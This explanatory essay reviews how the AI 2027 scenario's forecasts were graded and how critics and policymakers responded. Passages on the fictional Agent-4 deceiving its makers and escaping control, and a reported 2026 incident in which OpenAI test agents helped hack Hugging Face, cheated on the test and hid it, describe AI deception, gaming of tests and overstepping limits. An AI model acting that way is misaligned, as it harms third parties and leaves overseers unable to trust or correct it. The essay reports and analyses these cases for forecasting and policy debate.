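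Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. According to the article, the two forecasts need not go together, because someone can expect high scores and still expect human-level AI to take a long time if they think benchmarks measure progress towards it poorly. The low SWE-bench score is therefore evidence against an early date only to the extent that one trusts SWE-bench as a measure of that progress.

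### From a pace to a date

In the story, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence lasts from the start to the end of 2027. It begins in January, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32 (21 / 0.65), so the takeoff starts in December 2027. The same calculation puts its end in mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for that moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

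The conversion assumes that events will keep lagging behind the scenario by the same proportion. But most of the acceleration in the scenario comes from AI's help with research. If useful AI researchers arrive late, their help is delayed too, so small delays could grow. If AI starts to help earlier than expected, the lag could disappear quickly.

Another problem is that the authors graded their own predictions. They chose which ones to count, how to group them, and what to do when no good measurement existed, as with uplift and the size of secret training runs. They published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction, so others can redo the calculations, but many of the inputs are the team's own estimates.

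In the second grading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace of events at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. The rise from 65% is partly due to a change in what they counted, because they had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly. At 75% the takeoff would begin in about August 2027, and at 90% in March 2027.

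### How the authors' medians moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later throughout 2025 and earlier throughout 2026. The milestone they reported most prominently also changed, and in 2026 it was the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. This milestone should arrive before AGI, so the upper and lower parts of the table are not directly comparable.

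| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount |
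| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change to faster progress in agentic coding than they had expected. Time horizons had kept growing rapidly with new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

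By August the team had become less happy with time horizons for forecasting, since nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It gave more weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. In the simplest version, the speed that AI adds (uplift minus 1) doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the added speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The added speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting the automated coder in May 2028. The fuller model includes the effect of AI on AI research, among other things, and Kokotajlo's overall median was six months earlier.

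Even in August, Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. His AXRP interview came out that month, but he had recorded it earlier, so the dates he gives in it were no longer current.

### The figures for the end of 2026

At the end of 2026 in the scenario, the leading company has $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation, and AI research runs 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI. After the February grading, the team noted that revenue at the frontier companies had risen above the scenario's path. The valuation is a harder target, at five times what OpenAI was worth in October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report of 5 November, that Anthropic was preparing what could be the biggest initial public offering ever.

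Uplift, or how much AI speeds up people's work, matters most for the intelligence explosion, but the evidence on it was poor for most of the year. A randomized trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source programmers down. A later METR study found speedups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were probably too low. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speedup from AI at 4 times on average. Even a correct figure for coding would overstate the speedup of research as a whole, because researchers also wait for computing power to run their experiments.

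Much stronger evidence came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

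From these numbers, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. The scenario's figure of 1.9 covers only research on algorithms, while overall progress also depends on computing power, which AI was not yet speeding up. The April 2025 model averaged the speedups in the two, so a factor of 1.9 for algorithms corresponds to 1.45 for overall progress. The team estimated that AI-driven acceleration was now five months ahead of the scenario.

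Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's newer model had put the chance of a speedup this large by November at under 4%. Critics had said the April 2025 model predicted progress that was too fast, but its replacement now appeared to have predicted progress that was too slow. The team looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

Everyone who wrote the November update now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their probabilities for AGI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Most of the simple extrapolations they tried put the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027, but one based on employees' own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028.

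Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, found the acceleration similarly dramatic. Anthropic had told investors that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which was roughly a doubling of the earlier pace because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought the company had probably crossed that threshold already.

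Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also thought the team was right to move its dates earlier. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence that year as the default expectation.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew uneasy about what people inferred from them. METR's report is about the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often accept that this may come soon, but think a lack of data from other kinds of work will then hold AI up, and METR's evidence doesn't address that. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's researchers had more computing power for experiments. If so, AI caused less of the acceleration, and the five-month lead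 over the scenario would shrink or vanish.

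## How readers, critics and policymakers responded

A reader asked on the AI Futures Project's blog whom the team was writing for. Kokotajlo answered that the first priority was being correct, the second was explaining the ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience, and reaching specific powerful groups was "maybe third priority".

### Who read it

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the team's post on reactions to *AI 2027*, and 166,000 watched Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. Kokotajlo also went on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. Douthat (2025) interviewed him for the New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, and asked when Skynet, the murderous AI of the Terminator films, would be operational. Video adaptations got millions of views,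 according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that made one called *We're not ready for superintelligence*.

Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He guesses that people who come to AI safety through the scenario have a clearer picture of the threat than those who come to it in other ways.

Chinese-language coverage began within a day but mostly drew small audiences. The main exception was a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, with about 155,000 views, where many commenters objected to China's role as the antagonist. Two mainstream news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, ran an article that gave the scenario's timeline but left out every mention of China. A subtitled copy of the Patel interview ended before the section on the race with China. The scenario's website remained accessible in China even though it describes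 a coup there, so cautious writers and editors probably made the cuts on their own initiative, though outsiders can't be sure.

Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read AI 2027. In public remarks, Vance treated a pause in AI development as conceivable if AI escaped human control, but he worried that China would use the time to get ahead. Some people who had hoped the scenario would persuade him to support a pause called this a complete failure. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president was discussing a pause at all, since Washington had seen most new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade.

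### One leading company, and a China that wakes up

The AI 2027 team wanted specific disagreement and got a good deal of it. Max Harms, writing for MIRI, went through the scenario month by month. He thought it "very wrong" to give one American company a lead of three months or more, because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results, and companies spy on each other, so the followers keep catching up. The team replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that in an intelligence explosion even a short lead becomes a big gap in ability.

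In its February 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project estimated the lead among the top American companies at 0 to 2 months, compared with 3 to 9 in the scenario, so Harms was right on this point. The team's reply is still untested because it concerns a period of much faster progress. At the scenario's September 2027 speed of 50 times, a company one month ahead would have made about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress in that month. But a close race makes the slowdown ending harder to reach. In the story, OpenBrain can stop using Agent-4 because its American rivals are well behind and the President makes them sell it their computing power. A company with a lead of a few weeks could lose it during the first safety review.

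Harms also doubted the section set in mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and works hard to acquire computing power. He argued that societies rarely change their minds suddenly without a big event, and that China seemed content to follow closely behind. The team replied briefly that many of his points were good, but didn't address this one. In August 2026 the team judged the section more wrong than right, since it would probably have heard about a consolidation on that scale if it had happened. The scenario was more accurate about the gap between the countries, placing Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, when the team now measured a gap of about four months.

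Critics disagreed about whether the scenario understated or overstated the public's reaction. Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, expected more anger about AIs that can hack on their own, while Harms expected most people to find excuses for not taking AI seriously. In the scenario, 4% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem at one point in 2027, and 20% do so after the October leak. The team defended the 4% by pointing out that it is hard to raise an issue's score in Gallup's poll, where climate change had scored 1%. By August 2026, the results of the survey the team was tracking had not changed, and the team called public attention its biggest predictive error. It also suspected that it had picked a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year before.

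### Can one slow step hold everything up?

Steve Newman, a software engineer, criticized the speed of the takeoff in AI 2027. AI 2027 estimates that humans working without AI would need about a hundred years to reach superintelligence, and its scenario fits this work into about a year. Research would have to run at least 100 times faster, and Newman put the figure at 250. He argued that this is possible only if nearly every part of the work speeds up by that much.

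His argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share u of the original working time stays at its old speed and the rest becomes s times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/s)

Suppose that AI makes most research tasks 1,000 times faster:

| Share of the work that stays at its old speed | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times |
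| None | 1,000 times |

The 250-fold speedup Newman discussed would be possible only if at most 0.3% of the work, about one day in a year, stayed at human speed. Newman thought it very likely that at least one step would take longer than that.

The team endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote its next scenario. Greenblatt asked Newman to imagine copying the thousand best mathematicians a billion times each and running the copies at 1,000 times human speed. Mathematics also consists of many different tasks, but he would expect it to advance more than 1,000 times faster because the copies could do everything the originals did. Once an AI is better than every human researcher, no research task still requires a human. Greenblatt accepted that Newman's point applies to the earlier stage, when AI has automated only coding.

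Unlike mathematics, AI research needs computing power for experiments, and Greenblatt thought this could be a very important limit. He argued that better judgment about which experiments to run could get around much of it. He guessed that the best employee at an AI company gets ten times as much out of the same computing power as the median one. An AI that surpassed the best employee by twice that gap would get 100 times as much as the best employee (10 × 10). Greenblatt said he was guessing that judgment can improve that far beyond the human range, and the takeoff in 2027 depends heavily on whether it can.

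METR estimated that in 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past. Even if AI caused all of that acceleration, it wouldn't settle the question, because under Amdahl's law, the overall pace can double while almost half of the work still runs at its old speed. Newman's objection starts to matter at speedups much larger than anyone has measured.

### Would progress slow itself down?

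Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expected progress to slow as AI became more important. He thought AI startups would turn into ordinary corporate suppliers, customers would use computing power that could have gone to research, and the public would push back. The AI 2027 team replied that most of the important development in the scenario happens out of public view and takes about a year, and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long. It cited Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $30 billion that had never made a product. Leicht had anticipated this reply and thought the investments required would be too large to justify without successful products.

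Events have supported Leicht on that last point, since the leading companies have sold AI widely and their revenue has risen above the scenario's path. Customers also use much of the companies' computing power. According to estimates Kokotajlo cited in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend only about half of theirs on research and development. But AI progress sped up that year, so the constraints Leicht described have slowed it less than he expected, at least so far.

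Wei Dai, a longtime participant in debates on AI risk, questioned a turning point in the slowdown ending. He asked why Agent-4 lets the humans lock its shared memory when it knows the methods for detecting its misalignment and can read the company's network traffic. Kokotajlo called this a good objection that he had already considered. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might make the decision out of its sight. He added that Agent-4 does talk its way out in the race ending, and that anyone who thinks it would do so can take this as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

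Two critics bet money on their disagreement. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would be less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. If, as of April 2028, the new scenario is at least as accurate as the old one, Kulveit pays the team $800. Otherwise, the team pays him $100. One member of the team thought that, even at 8:1, Kokotajlo was "basically giving money away" to Kulveit.

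The *AI 2027* team had also hoped for rival scenarios, and they welcomed Yitzi's timeline of a crash, a war and protests. But Lifland told AXRP he was disappointed that few high-quality ones followed, given how much attention the original got. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, but they aren't a step-by-step rebuttal of *AI 2027*. Most critics found it easier to say which event was wrong than to write what would happen instead. As a result, there are still few alternatives to compare the scenario with when real events depart from it.

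### Can a scenario make itself come true?

Another worry is that the story could do harm if people believe it. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a podcast episode about American and Chinese AI policy, list *AI 2027* among the scenarios that "hyperstition the race", or help create the race by describing it. If American officials read that China will steal their models and rush to catch up, they have a reason to rush first. Chinese officials who see this then have a reason to steal the models and rush to catch up, as the story predicted.

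"AI 2027" plainly doesn't recommend racing, since almost everyone dies in its race ending. But readers can easily accept the rivalry and ignore the warning, as Vance's comment on a pause shows. It is harder to show that the scenario caused anyone to race. Washington already saw AI as a contest with China, and in China the most prominent coverage left the race out. The Chinese awakening that the scenario predicted for mid-2026 had not happened by that August.

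The other version of the worry is that the scenario could influence how AIs themselves behave. Companies train language models on text from the internet, which now includes a detailed account of an AI that deceives its makers and gets away with it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the general argument in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models* (2025), published a month before the scenario. He worried that models could learn from such texts how an AI is expected to behave, and suggested that companies filter the texts out of the training data.

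*AI 2027* itself partly answers this objection. In its account, learning to predict internet text lets a model imitate many kinds of author, and later training gives it a personality and drives. Agent-4 becomes misaligned mainly because of what that later training rewards. If this is right, one more story about a treacherous AI matters little, especially after decades of films and novels on the theme. If Turner is right instead, companies can remove such stories from their training data, so nobody has to stop publishing forecasts. The race version of the objection has no such remedy, because nobody can filter what officials read.

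### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagreed with the whole picture. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published the same month as the scenario, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new method first has to become a useful product, and then people and organizations have to change how they work, which is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to remain in control and much future work to consist of supervising AI.

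In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that alignment is unsolved, and that AIs should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology before strong AGI, but that strong AGI built and deployed in the next few years would not be one. They wanted more transparency from AI companies and governments with enough expertise to notice a secret intelligence explosion.

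The main remaining disagreement was over how likely strong AGI is to come soon. The answer matters a great deal for how drastic a policy should be, but much less for transparency, which both groups support either way.

### Testing policies against a story

The team's tabletop exercises were its first use of scenarios for policy. Each player pursues the aims of a role, such as a president or a company, so a plan that needs someone to act against their own interests tends to fail in the game. In 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed a written version called scenario scrutiny, in which anyone proposing a policy for advanced AI tries to write a plausible story where the policy makes things better. If they can't, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

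Its main example is legal liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their AI does. Suppose Congress has passed such a law before the scenario's vote on Agent-4 in the autumn of 2027. The law may have prevented some risky products by then, but it does little about the choice OpenBrain faces, because no court will be left to award damages if Agent-4 takes over.

The team accepts that liability may work well against other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI, and that a modest policy doesn't have to solve everything. How well a policy does in the test therefore depends on which scenario someone picks. The team thinks relying too much on one scenario is perhaps the method's biggest risk, and says a policy should also work in many other plausible futures.

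A policy that fails in the scenario's autumn of 2027 can still be useful in the years before it, as an incident in July 2026 shows. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking ability, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. The AIs were misbehaving, but the victim was identifiable and the courts were still functioning. An advocacy group sued OpenAI, and Senator Josh Hawley argued for liability, saying "if you break it, you pay for it".

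### From prediction to recommendation

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario of what the project thinks governments *should* do. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan also slows research, makes AI companies disclose more, and spreads power across more companies and countries. Alexander called it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* had combined a forecast of what governments would do with the hope of getting lucky on alignment. Lifland agreed with his AXRP interviewer that the new scenario reverses this, making hopeful assumptions about governments and forecasting the technical work.

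Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, quickly dismissed the plan's premise that superintelligence is so dangerous. A reader who admired the plan raised a better objection on the team's blog, arguing that the plan assumes political leaders will see AI and relations with China as one problem by 2028, as people in AI safety do. The reader also objected that the plan leaves out an obvious alternative, in which a government that fears the AI companies simply takes them over. This omission is a real gap by the standard of scenario scrutiny, because the story doesn't account for a plausible actor's strong incentive.

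On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified at the Senate subcommittee hearing that Hawley had called to examine the Hugging Face attack and similar dangers. His five-minute talk didn't mention *AI 2027* but described the same mechanism. He gave about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said humans would then be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on the AIs' own explanations of what was going on. He feared that if something like the Hugging Face attack happened with much more capable AIs, people might not notice until it was too late.

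He recommended far more transparency, because OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, and for only six days. He also recommended moving computing power away from automating AI research. If OpenAI and Anthropic cut research and development from about half of their computing power to, say, 10%, they would have more for customers and safety work. Legislating this would be much easier than negotiating a treaty with China, but it would slow only companies subject to American law.

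The senators immediately raised that problem. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and the Democrat Gary Peters also worried about falling behind. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, asked why China, which restricts the internet and social media so severely, would let rogue AI agents operate freely in its economy.
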